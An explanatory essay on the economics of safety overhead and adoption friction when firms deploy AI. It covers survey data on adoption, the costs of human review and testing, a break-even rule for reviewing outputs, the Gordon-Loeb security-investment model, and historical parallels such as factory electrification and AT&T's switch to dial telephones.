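# Why Firms Pay for AI Oversight or Skip It: Lessons from Earlier Technology Adoption

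## What safety overhead and adoption friction are

Safety overhead is the money, time and speed an organisation gives up to keep an AI system it uses from causing harm. Adoption friction is anything inside or around a firm that makes a new technology slower or more expensive to put to use than its price suggests. Economists have studied friction for decades, in the spread of computers, business software and cloud services. Safety overhead is a newer subject, and both arise whenever a firm adopts AI.

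A motor insurer that wants a language model to read claim files and draft decisions (pay, refuse, or ask for more evidence) needs much more than a subscription. Before launch, its staff have to collect a few thousand closed claims, remove the personal data, and settle the right decision for each, though experienced handlers will disagree about some. They then have to run the model on those claims and count its mistakes, including whether it refuses some groups of customers more often than others. The insurer also needs a screen that shows handlers each draft beside the evidence and lets them overrule it, and enough handlers to use that screen properly. It needs a log of every draft and correction, and a person whose job includes reading it. It needs a way to switch the model off, and staff who can still decide claims without it. Drafts that take seconds to write also wait in a queue until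 a handler reviews them.

The example is plausible. Insurers and international banks lead the British financial sector in AI use, according to an Insurance Times article on a January 2026 report by the UK parliament's Treasury Committee.

The insurer is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or products. The company that built the model is the *developer*. The deployer can check the system in three ways. *Evaluation* means testing the system on the deployer's own data and tasks, before use or after a change, so the developer's published benchmark scores do not count. *Oversight* means people reviewing, approving or stopping what the system does. *Monitoring* means continuously recording and checking the system in use to catch errors, unauthorised actions, or drift (a slow change in how well the system performs, for instance because new claims no longer resemble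 the old ones).

These activities cost money on different schedules. Over T years and N outputs, a deployer's safety overhead is roughly

F + R × T + c × N

where F is the one-off cost, R the recurring cost per year and c the cost per output. Building the first test set, the review screen and the logging falls under F. Rerunning the tests each time the developer changes the model falls under R, along with the monitoring software, the analyst who reads the alerts and the refresher training. The handler's minutes on each draft, and the delay to the customer, make up most of c. Suppose the insurer handles 100,000 claims a year and a proper review takes five minutes. That is about 8,300 hours, or five full-time staff. If handlers review one draft in ten, it is half a post. The numbers are invented, but they show why c attracts attention: it grows with every claim, and a manager can cut it without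 cancelling anything, simply by asking handlers to be quicker.

An earlier, related idea from AI safety research is the "alignment tax" (some write "safety tax"), a phrase Paul Christiano popularised in a 2019 talk. It means the extra cost or lost performance of an AI system that does what people intend, compared with one that does not. A developer bears most of this tax once per model, through research, training and lost capability, and can spread it over all its customers. A deployer has to pay for checking the system in its own setting, and then for every output that a person reads.

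### Where friction comes from

Language models have become cheaper and easier to use, yet the gap in AI adoption between large and small firms has persisted, according to *More than just plug and play*, a study of UK businesses by Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026). If price were the main obstacle, adoption should have evened out by now. Several kinds of obstacle other than the subscription fee are holding firms back.

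Cost is still a barrier to adoption. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 US manufacturing plants, which cited cost and the lack of an applicable use case most often, followed by expertise. The data describe 2021, before ChatGPT, when AI in a factory seldom meant a monthly subscription, so the emphasis on cost may be out of date. The finding on use cases is probably less dated. A firm may not know what AI would be good for in its own work, and Coyle and colleagues list this uncertainty among the reasons AI may demand more of an organisation than earlier information technology did.

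Lack of skills is a recurring barrier to adoption. In June 2026, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked businesses what had prevented or delayed their use of AI. Around 18% of firms with 100 to 249 employees named insufficient expertise, while between 7% and 14% of firms, depending on size, named cost. Some 41% of firms with ten or more employees reported no barrier at all. That figure overstates how easily firms adopt AI, because the ONS left out firms that had not tried to use it, and those firms have the most friction to report.

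Process redesign is harder to measure with a questionnaire. At the insurer, the same handler used to gather the evidence and decide the claim. When a model writes the draft, the handler reviews it instead, and the firm has to decide who signs the letter, how many reviews an hour are reasonable and who answers the complaint. Coyle and colleagues trace this point to Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, who found in the early 2000s that computers raised productivity only where firms also restructured their work and management. A firm's productivity can therefore fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

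Old systems also delay adoption. In the McElheran data, plants that used AI tended to have cloud computing and predictive analytics, but older on-site IT was not associated with AI use in the same way. A firm can have plenty of computers and still not be ready for AI. An insurer that stores its claims on a thirty-year-old system, for example, has to extract the files before a model can read them.

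Employee concerns were among the less common barriers British firms reported in the ONS figures, although people often expect staff resistance to matter most. The ONS also found that 55% of employees said they used AI for work or education, against 35% of businesses. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first includes self-employed people and use for study, but the ONS suggests that some employees are using AI tools independently. This matters for safety overhead because employers cannot test or monitor tools they do not know about. Larger businesses were also much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used AI.

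Safety overhead and adoption friction overlap. Coyle and colleagues, citing earlier work by Ajay Agrawal and others, note that AI needs continuing supervision, while other technologies need installing only once. Supervision is therefore part of the cost of adopting AI, and a firm that budgets for it realistically will adopt later than one that does not. Friction also makes oversight harder. Building a test set takes expertise, and monitoring takes systems that can produce a usable log, so a firm that struggles to adopt AI will usually struggle to check it.

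### How widely firms use AI

Economy-wide estimates of AI adoption in 2026 range from less than a fifth of firms to more than two thirds. In *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), the investor Nathan Benaich explains that the estimates differ because asking a company whether it uses AI, observing a payment and measuring a financial return answer different questions.

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, run every two weeks, is at the low end of estimates of AI use. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. By the two weeks to 4 October 2026 it had reached 24.6%, up from 17.3% the previous November, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the official data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

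An average over firms gives small and large firms equal weight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper on the winter of 2025–26, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, or 32% when weighted by employment. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) charts Census data showing AI use at 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees and between 21% and 24% in every size class below 50 employees.

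Willison also explains that the whole series shouldn't be read as a single trend because the Bureau changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services"; it now asks about "any of its business functions". The rate for large firms was around 12% under the old question and 30% under the new one a few months later. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the question has asked about "Super Intelligence", which may affect the answers.

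European figures are higher. The ONS found that 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from 12% in September 2023. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on 3,503 telephone interviews held between January and April. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that this survey put AI use at 32%, double the 16% of a year earlier. In Finland the share reached 55% in spring 2026, up 17 percentage points in a year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

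Estimates are higher still when senior executives answer the survey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms use AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The ONS notes that the survey's figure for Britain alone is 71%, twice the ONS's own estimate. It attributes the difference partly to the size of the firms in each sample and partly to who answers, since executives consider the whole company while other surveys pick up use in particular functions.

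Estimates from payment records fall in between. Benaich reports that Ramp, which handles business spending, found that 55.9% of the US businesses in its transaction sample paid for an AI product in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes what looks like the same index as covering "more than half of all businesses", which is too broad a claim for data from one company's customers.

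Most firms that use AI use it lightly, and for decisions about checking, depth of use matters more than the share of firms that use AI at all. Among British firms with ten or more employees that use AI, only 10% told the ONS that they used it extensively. The average adopter had 1.6 AI technologies in June 2026, barely up from 1.4 in late 2023. In the four-country survey, 89% of executives saw no effect of AI on sales per employee over the previous three years, though on average the executives surveyed expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three. Models have improved a great deal since that survey closed in January 2026, but it still means that many firms have had to decide what to spend on checks while the benefit of the system was a forecast.

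### Whether friction crowds out checks or buys time for them

A hard rollout can leave less staff time for safety, because adoption friction and safety overhead take up the same people's time. At the insurer, the handlers who could judge the test cases are also learning the new software, and the engineer who could build the log is busy getting files out of the old claims system. If that work overruns and the launch date doesn't change, the test set is an obvious thing to shrink.

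Slow adoption could also have the opposite effect. While an insurer spends a year connecting the model, no customer receives a wrong refusal from it, and the insurer has time to build checks before they are needed. Some people therefore regard slow adoption as a protection, though the checks will be ready only if someone uses the year to build them.

British finance offers evidence for both. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, the sector's conduct regulator. Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) reports that 86% of firms used AI, and Tech Monitor gives the figure from the 2022 survey as 58%. According to a Chinese news site's summary, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), about 80% of respondents had deployed agents, which are AI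 systems that carry out tasks in several steps by themselves, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. This looks like restraint, but outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of such third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety.

About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, all of them regulated and self-reporting, so the percentages are rough. Firms may be choosing the easier kind of caution, since withholding autonomy from an agent requires only a decision, while testing a supplier's system requires staff and data. A low rate of automation is also a poor measure of the quality of oversight. In a European Commission poll of small and mid-sized companies, covered in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions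 falters* (2026), only 2% fully automated decisions, but a company whose managers accept every AI suggestion would count among the other 98%.

How adoption friction affects oversight depends largely on whether a firm can start using the system before the checks are ready. If a claims model cannot run until the files are clean and the handlers have their screen, the work that delays the launch also prepares for evaluation and oversight. But the ONS found that free-to-use software was the most common route to AI in several industries, including manufacturing and retail. If a claims handler can paste a file into a free chatbot without waiting for the official system, friction delays only the official system, which keeps a log.

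## What checking an AI system costs, and when it pays

When AI takes over work that professionals would otherwise do by hand, most of the added cost of safety is the reviewer's time, and the model costs very little in comparison. Whether review is worth the money depends on how much each review costs, how many outputs need one, and how much an uncaught error costs.

### The cost of one review

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, measured review time on tasks that professionals in 44 occupations drew from their own work. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, professionals took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task, worth $361 at median US wages. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, worth $86. GPT-5 produced the attempt in about four and a half minutes for less than a dollar, so the review cost over a hundred times as much as the draft.

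The review figure is rough. It may be too high because the graders compared two or more versions of the same work, which probably takes longer than checking one, and too low because experienced reviewers earn more than the median wage. A supervisor would often have read the human version too, so not all of the $86 is an added cost.

In *The Checking Problem*, a study of AI in regulated finance, Ahuja (2026) argues that the economic case for a tool depends on the *review ratio*, the cost of checking an output relative to the cost of producing it. Checking a management fee that a model has copied from a fund document takes seconds, so the tool pays even if a person checks every field. In judgement-heavy work, checking an answer can cost nearly as much as working it out, in which case the tool does not pay. The average review ratio in GDPval lies between these cases, at 24% in money and 27%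 in time.

The review ratio also sets a minimum success rate. If a professional reviews every draft and redoes the bad ones from scratch, the firm saves the full cost of the work on each good draft but pays for the model and the review on every draft. It therefore saves money only if the share of good drafts exceeds the review ratio, plus a little for the model. In GDPval, that threshold is about 28%. Reviewers preferred GPT-4o's work to the human version 12.5% of the time, and a professional using it this way would have been slower than one working alone. They preferred GPT-5's work 39% of the time, and using it made the work 1.12 times faster, although GPT-5 produced its drafts 90 times faster than a person.

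Models have improved since, and fewer drafts need redoing, but people still have to review them. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that if a person still spends 109 minutes on every output, the GDPval work can go at most about 3.6 times faster with GPT-5, even if every draft is perfect.

Some firms will have another model do the review, which is cheap compared with a human reviewer but can still multiply the computing bill. According to *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent costs 3.0 to 3.9 times as much to run when it checks each of its steps, and 2.1 to 2.3 times as much when a small local model checks them. Checks can recover some of this cost by stopping the agent before it wastes effort. If the agent checks 15% of its steps, its runs must become 22% shorter to break even, or 10% shorter if the local model does the checking. The largest reductions observed were 17% and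 19%, so occasional checks by a cheap model can pay for themselves, but checks by the agent's own model did not.

*VEX-Bench* (2026) found that fact-checking an AI-written article with a search-equipped agent cost over 20 cents, while the cheapest models wrote the article for about a tenth of a cent. That gap is bad news for anyone trying to police misinformation, because someone else writes the articles they check. A firm deciding whether to use AI should instead compare the 20 cents with the cost of writing the article by hand, which is far higher.

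### How many outputs need a review

A firm can skip part of the review if it can tell which outputs are likely to be wrong. Ahuja tested this on six document tasks, including screening names against a list and reconciling account balances, with four models and three versions of the tool. The first version only did the task, the second also had to cite its source and state its confidence, and the third did all of this and then reread and corrected its work. Ahuja calculated how much of the output a person would have to inspect, starting with the least confident answers, to keep the remaining errors at or below 1%.

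Reviewers had to check 100% of the plain tool's output because they had no basis for skipping any of it. With citations and stated confidence, the share fell to 49%. The self-correcting version reduced it to 44% but took 2.3 times as long to respond as the plain tool. It held the 1% limit in 16 of 20 configurations, compared with 17 of 20 for the version without self-correction. Ahuja describes the self-correcting version as the only one that failed to hold the limit, but the two are hard to tell apart on this measure.

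A successful demonstration is a poor guide to how much review a tool will need. Of Ahuja's 72 combinations of task, model and tool, 57 could get a whole case right in a single run, but only 32 met a production standard that included 99% accuracy across all repeats and an informative confidence signal. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones, so the gap is probably wider in practice. Ahuja measured how much output needs review but did not time any reviewers, so the review ratio is argued rather than measured.

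In *READY or Not*, a study from the AI data company Scale AI, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat the amount of review as something to optimise. The firm first decides how reliable the AI and its reviewers must be together. The READY method then compares oversight policies on past cases and picks the cheapest one that meets the target. Finally, it tests that policy, unchanged, on cases not used to choose it. The policy qualifies only if the lower end of a 95% confidence estimate of its reliability is at or above the target.

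Their example is a clinical audit, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. They ran 16 AI systems on 750 cases and used half the cases to choose each policy and half to test it. Every policy had the same form: accept the answer if the agent's stated confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise send the case to a clinician. If the system accepts a share c of answers, of which a share a are right, and reviewers get a share h of their cases right, the reliability of the whole is

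c × a + (1 − c) × h

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h is 90%. At a target of 76%, two systems with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases by itself, and clinicians had to review 39.2% of all cases. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 72.5%, but clinicians had to review 29.6%, because its stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

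The Sonnet 5 policy required about 2.3 reviews for each error removed, and the GPT-5.4 policy required about 3.9. This comparison is rough because the starting and final accuracies come from different halves of the data. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the system that needed more reviews per error removed.

Two failures in the same study show why testing on new cases matters. A policy for the model GLM-5.2 required review of only 10.9% of cases and reached an estimated 76.2%, but it did not qualify because the low end of its confidence range was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, so there was no workable threshold and the method sent every case to a clinician.

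The weakest part of the study is its assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time, because nobody reviewed the cases. Clinicians would receive the cases the agent was least sure of, which are probably harder for them too. The assumption also makes any target above 90% unreachable, and at a target of 85% every system needed review of more than 90% of cases. Chatrath and colleagues report that reviewers would have to be right about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5's policy to pass and 81% for GPT-5.4's. A hospital could check its own reviewers against those figures before relying on the result.

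### The cost of running tests

Testing a system before launch requires computing time and, usually, experts. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the cost of 242 agent runs at about $46,000, or $190 a run. The runs come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison that used September 2025 prices. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a common set of software repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars, and that a related test with images costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. Teams may run such a test dozens of times while developing a system, and thirty passes at $300 each would cost $9,000.

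Published prices are unreliable for budgeting. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that leaderboard costs for software agents differed from standardised estimates by a factor of up to 11.7. Testing only on medium-difficulty tasks, a common way to save money, can also lead to an underestimate of the full test's cost.

Expert time costs more than computing when answers can't be marked automatically. At the GDPval rate of $86 a review, having one expert review one attempt at each of the 220 tasks would cost about $19,000. OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for expert review.

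### The break-even rule

These costs fit into a simple rule for deciding whether to review. The symbols are as follows, with values for an invented example. (R here is the cost of a repair, and F covers both the one-off and the yearly costs of checking.)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | cost of doing the task by hand | $20 |
| M | cost of doing it with AI, before any checks | $1 |
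| V | cost of reviewing one output | $5 |
| r | share of outputs that people review | 0 to 100% |
| e | share of outputs with an error | 4% |
| d | share of errors that a review catches | 75% |
| R | cost of repairing a caught error | $20 |
| L | cost to the firm of an uncaught error | varies |
| F, N | fixed costs of checking, number of tasks | varies |

Using AI saves H − M on each task. Review costs rV per task on average. Reviewers catch errors on a share erd of tasks, and each of those costs R to repair. The remaining errors, a share e(1 − rd), reach the customer and cost L each. The gain per task is therefore

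H − M − rV − erdR − e(1 − rd)L − F/N

Reviewing one more output costs V. With probability ed it also turns an error that would have cost L into one that costs R. Review therefore pays when

V < ed(L − R)

In the example, ed is 3%, so a $5 review pays only if L − R is more than about $167, which means L must be more than about $187. If an uncaught error costs $100, the firm gains $15 per task without review and $12.40 if it reviews everything, so it should skip the review. If an uncaught error costs $300, the firm gains $7 per task without review and $10.40 with it.

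The fixed costs affect whether a firm should set up checking at all, but not whether one more review pays. If the test set, review screen and monitoring cost $200,000, they add $0.20 a task over a million tasks and $20 a task over ten thousand. When an error costs $300, review raises the gain by $3.40 a task, so the firm needs about 59,000 tasks to recover the $200,000. A firm with fewer tasks may reasonably skip checks that would pay at a firm with more.

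The rule also implies abrupt changes in how much a firm should review. The gain is linear in r, so if all outputs look alike, the firm should review all of them or none. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a similar cost model and finds that small changes in the worker's or the AI's ability can switch the best choice among doing the work by hand, using AI with checks, and using AI without checks.

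Lijo saw something like this in an experiment with AI reviewers. Each reviewer could check up to nine figures in a short financial brief, and the instructions gave the error rate and the costs of checking and of missing an error. In 96% of cases the reviewer checked either nothing or all nine figures, and the switch from nothing to all nine came between error rates of 2% and 5%. The instructions implied a break-even rate of 4.5%. Because the reviewers were software following instructions, the result is weak evidence of how human staff would behave.

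A better model can therefore let more errors reach customers. When an uncaught error costs $300, review costs more than it saves if the error rate is below about 2.4%. At an error rate of 2.5%, the firm reviews everything, and about 6 outputs in a thousand reach customers with an error. If a new model lowers the rate to 2.3%, the firm stops reviewing and that number rises to 23. The firm is still better off by about 35 cents a task.

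### Which outputs to review

Reviewing a random share of outputs is rarely the best use of reviewers if some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose the 4% error rate is an average, with errors in 16% of outputs for a fifth of the tasks and 1% for the rest. The table compares the gain per task under four policies, before fixed costs.

| Policy | L = $100 | L = $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $15.00 | $7.00 |
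| Review a random fifth | $14.48 | $7.68 |
| Review everything | $12.40 | $10.40 |
| Review the riskiest fifth | $15.92 | $12.72 |

Reviewing the riskiest fifth of tasks is best in both columns. When an error costs $100, this makes review worthwhile for a firm that would otherwise skip it, because review is worth $9.60 on a risky task and 60 cents on a safe one, and costs $5 on either. When an error costs $300, the firm loses 40 cents on each risky task even with review, so it would do slightly better to handle those tasks by hand and use AI only for the others.

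Sorting works only if the firm has some sign of which tasks are risky, and an AI system's stated confidence is a weak sign. Chatrath and colleagues measured how well each system's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 16 systems scored between 0.56 and 0.71. On Ahuja's summarisation task, which used real filings, the average was 0.52, barely above chance.

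Confidence is also only part of the risk, because V < ed(L − R) depends on the cost of an error as well as its likelihood. Ahuja's measure and the clinical-audit policies both weight every error equally, but an insurer shouldn't. A model may have very high confidence in refusing a large claim for a house fire and fairly low confidence in its decision on a lost umbrella, but the refusal probably still deserves the reviewer's time. The insurer already knows the size of each claim, so it can sort claims by cost without the model.

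### How much to spend on a check

So far the review has been a fixed product that costs $5 and catches 75% of errors. Firms can also choose how thorough a check to buy, and the standard model for that kind of choice comes from computer security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm that can spend an amount z to protect some information. Without the extra spending, an attack succeeds with probability v. With it, the probability falls to S(z, v), and each further dollar achieves less than the one before. If L is the potential loss (already multiplied by the probability of an attack), the firm's net benefit is

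[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The firm should spend until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. For two broad families of the function S, Gordon and Loeb proved that this point always comes before spending reaches 1/e of the expected loss vL, or about 37%. (The e in this bound is Euler's number, about 2.718, and has nothing to do with the error rate.)

The bound is easiest to see when spending reduces the risk exponentially, so that S = v × exp(−kz), where k is a constant. The variable x is k times the expected loss, and it measures how effective protection is relative to what is at stake. The firm should spend until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. This gives z = ln(x)/k, which is a share ln(x)/x of the expected loss. The share is highest when x = e, where it equals 1/e. When x is lower, protection works too poorly to justify much spending, and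 when x is below 1 the firm should spend nothing. When x is higher, a small amount of money removes most of the risk.

Lijo's model of a human reviewer has the same form. It assumes that the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with checking time. Suppose 4% of drafts contain an error, finding one takes five minutes on average, and an error takes ten minutes to fix now or ten hours to undo later. The avoidable loss then averages 23.6 minutes per draft, and the best checking time is 7.8 minutes, about a third of that.

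Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% bound holds for every S that meets their basic assumptions, and Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it does not. According to the review *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the bound to many more functions. Willemson's counterexamples start from risks that a firm can remove completely for a fixed sum b, so that spending z leaves a breach probability of v(1 − z/b)^k, where k sets the shape of the curve. Under the original assumptions, the best spending can approach 50% of the expected loss. If the curve can be slightly less smooth, k can approach 1 and the best spending approaches 100% of the expected loss. Hausken had earlier found curves of a different shape that exceed the bound, but these departed further from the original model.

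Reviewing AI outputs one at a time resembles Willemson's extreme case. If all tasks carry the same risk, each review removes the same amount of it, so returns do not diminish until every output has been reviewed. In the example with L at $300, errors cost the firm an expected $12 a task without review, and it is right to spend $5 a task, or 42% of that loss, on checking. Fixed costs can push the share higher. Gordon and Loeb also say that their 37% bound depends on the firm already having basic security, which many firms adopting AI lack for their AI systems. A firm therefore shouldn't use 37% as a cap on its AI oversight budget.

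The bound also weakens when someone is trying to cause the error. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who chooses targets rationally and finds that a firm may do best to spend as much as the whole potential loss. An insurer that reviews only large claims has a similar problem, since a fraudster who learns the threshold will submit claims just below it.

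### What the rule leaves out

To apply the rule, a firm needs to know its error rate, which it can learn only by checking outputs. Lijo explains that to be 95% confident the rate is below some level q, the firm needs about 3/q reviewed outputs in a row with no errors. In the example with L at $300, review costs more than it saves when the error rate is below 2.4%. Establishing that the rate is below that level takes about 125 reviews in a row with no errors found, which costs about $630. That is cheap for one kind of task, but Chatrath and colleagues require new runs whenever the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes materially, so the firm may have to pay it repeatedly.

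Underestimating an AI system's error rate does more harm than overestimating it. When Lijo told AI reviewers that 3% of drafts contained an error and the true figure was 30%, they checked about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than reviewers who knew the true rate. As a result, 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong number, compared with none when the reviewers knew the true rate. Based on the times given in the instructions, the false figure saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of later damage. Telling the reviewers to treat the stated rate as unverified did not help, and many called it unverified and then checked nothing.

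The cost of an uncaught error is often harder to estimate than the error rate, so a firm can instead ask only whether an error costs more than the break-even amount, which was $187 in the example. Lijo applies this test to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and others, in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen to be beyond its abilities. Those who also received an overview of prompting finished 11.5 minutes faster than colleagues without AI but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. The time saved was worth it only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right, which is unlikely for advice that a client has acted on. L also covers only what the firm itself pays, so harm to others counts only if it comes back as a claim, a fine or lost business.

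Rare disasters are easy to leave out of L, the average cost of an error. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human, and about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning that using the work would have been harmful or dangerously wrong. If 3% of the errors in the worked example cost $10,000 each and the rest cost $100, L is $397 and reviewing everything pays. But a $10,000 error occurs only about once in 830 tasks. After 500 unreviewed tasks, the firm would more likely than not have seen none, and would conclude from its records that an error costs $100 and that review isn't worth the money.

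An average also doesn't show how large a single loss can be. Gordon and Loeb assume a firm that cares only about the average result. They say their model is not meant for catastrophic losses, since a firm facing ruin would pay more than the average loss to avoid it. The READY method lets users add a limit on severe outcomes, such as a cap on the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. The clinical audit did not use such a limit at its 76% target.

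Errors that occur together can cause a large loss in a single year even when the average gain stays the same. Suppose a firm has 10,000 tasks a year and an uncaught error costs $100. If errors are independent, about 400 tasks go wrong each year and the firm gains about $150,000 without review. If instead there is a 4% chance each year that a bad update makes every output wrong, and no errors otherwise, the average gain is still $150,000, but the firm loses $810,000 in a bad year.

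Random sampling is very useful here, although it was a poor policy in the earlier table. Reviewing one output in fifty costs 10 cents a task. If a review catches 75% of errors, this would reveal the fault after about 67 tasks on average. The firm could then switch the system off, having lost several thousand dollars instead of a million. The formula leaves out this benefit because it counts only the error that the reviewer catches, not the warning it gives about the others.

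The sampling rate need not be constant either. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, extend the security model to attacks that arrive in bursts, where one attack makes another more likely for a while. They find that a firm does better by raising its spending when attacks begin than by spending at a fixed rate. A firm using AI could similarly review one output in fifty in normal times and all of them for a period after a serious error, if it has kept enough reviewers.

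## Complementary investments and the early loss of productivity

The break-even rule assumes that AI saves the same amount on every task from the first day. In practice, a major technology usually needs *complementary investment* in training, process redesign, data and software before it pays off. A firm's productivity can fall while it makes that investment, and the firm starts paying for checking at about the same time.

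### Factories and electric motors

The usual historical comparison is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David used in a 1990 article to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Edison opened the first central generating stations for lighting in 1881, but electricity still provided only about 5% of the mechanical drive in US manufacturing in 1899 and 11% in 1904 (David 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*). By 1929, 45 years after factories first used electric motors, the share had reached about 78% (Devine 1983).

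A steam-powered factory had a central engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners first used electric motors to turn sections of this shafting, each driving a group of machines, and left the building and the order of work unchanged. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that the larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Managers could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant. But this required building a new factory or thoroughly rebuilding the old one, and an owner whose steam-era plant still worked had little reason to pay for that.

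The gains arrived in the 1920s. Total factor productivity in US manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital together) had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

Electricity was only part of the cause. Power became much cheaper in real terms after about 1914. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade before, which gave firms another reason to reorganise. David and Wright also argue that electrified plants were vulnerable to disruption, which made reliable, long-serving workers more valuable.

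### Computers and reorganised work

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US total factor productivity grew by about 1.45% a year between 1929 and 1966, but by only 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989. David compares the personal computers (PCs) of the 1980s to the motors that turned the old shafts. Companies added the PCs to their mainframes and often used them as little more than terminals, so they paid for both systems without changing how the work was done.

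In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1999) used evidence from individual firms to test whether computers, reorganised work and skilled staff are complements, meaning that each is worth more to a firm that has the others. If so, firms that have one should tend to have the others, and firms that combine them should be more productive than the separate effects would predict. They found evidence of both. Firms that used more information technology gave line workers broader jobs, left more decisions to them and relied more on self-managing teams. In the published version, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) added new products and services to the analysis and found that these were complements too.

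The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that good computers, skilled people and sensibly organised work make one another more valuable, because a well-run firm might have all three even if they did not.

### AT&T's long switch to dial telephones

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) is the most detailed history of a single company's complementary investments. It describes how AT&T replaced telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, with mechanical switches. An inventor outside the company built the first mechanical switch in 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 and completed the change only in 1978. The delay is surprising because AT&T had capital, enormous scale and its own equipment factory, and operators made up more than half its workforce.

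Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets, helped callers who had the wrong number and noticed when a connection failed. A dial exchange needed other ways to do all of this, as well as new handsets, new directories, customers who knew how to dial and, in some cases, a new building. Callers had been asking for an exchange by name, which they could not do with a numeric dial until AT&T put letters beside the numbers.

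Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to explain why a firm might not automate even one task in such a system. Suppose a company has several activities, and each needs a task of its own and a shared task, such as connecting calls. Automating either task lowers the cost of an activity. Using the same technology for both, whether manual or automatic, also lowers it because the two tasks fit together. Say an activity costs $100 before any savings, automating one task saves $10, and a good fit saves $15. The activity then costs $85 if both tasks are manual, $90 if the company automates only the shared one, and $65 if it automates both. Feigenbaum and Gross prove that when the fit is worth more than the saving on a single task, partial automation never pays, however cheap the machine is.

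They also looked for these wider changes in census records. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of telephone operators fell by nearly half after the switch to dial, while the numbers of clerks and mechanics grew. Some of the new staff probably did work that operators had done alongside connecting calls.

The need for complementary changes explains why adoption started slowly better than it explains why adoption took so long to finish. Mechanical switching was most valuable in big cities, where the number of possible connections had become unmanageable, and it took decades of growth and better equipment before it paid in small towns. Some technologies also don't need a reorganisation. Feigenbaum and Gross cite hybrid seed corn, which farmers adopted quickly without changing much else, and fraud detection in financial transactions, a use of AI that fits into an existing process. Such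 an AI system may cause very little disruption.

### The J-curve model

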